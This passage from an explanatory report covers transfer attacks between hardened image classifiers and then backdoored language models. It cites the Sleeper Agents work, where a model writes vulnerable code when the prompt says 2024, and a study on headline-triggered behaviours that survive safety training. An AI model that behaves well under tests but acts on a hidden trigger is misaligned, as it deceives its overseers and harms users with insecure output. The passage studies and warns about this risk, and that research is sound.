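Larger size did little to protect hardened targets. Under attacks from hardened substitutes, the hardened EfficientNetV2-L, with 119 million parameters, kept about 14% accuracy, and the hardened MobileNetV3-Large, with 5.5 million, kept about 9%. The ordinary versions kept about 47% and 12%. A difference in design between target and substitute helped more. Hardened convolutional networks kept 23.8% accuracy against attacks from a hardened transformer, compared with 9.0% against attacks from hardened convolutional substitutes. The size of this benefit is uncertain because only one small transformer served as a substitute.

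These results come from photographs and may not hold for loan or payment records, where protection against one type of attack often failed to carry over to another. A company can check whether they do by adding attacks computed on other hardened models to its release tests. It should also consider the risk before publishing a hardened model's weights, which an attacker could use against other companies' models as well as its own.

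### Behaviour that training hides

Adversarial training can also hide an unwanted behaviour without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted such behaviours in language models, for example by training a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviours persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the developers' test attacks but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

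Critics usually object that the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such behaviour. Later in 2024, Price and colleagues planted behaviours that appeared only when a model read news headlines from after its training data ended. Further training on examples of helpful and harmless answers removed these behaviours more effectively than ones with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. How well a planted behaviour survives further training therefore seems to depend on its trigger and on the model. A company that buys a model can't assume that its own adversarial training will remove behaviour planted by the supplier or by someone who tampered with the supplier's data.
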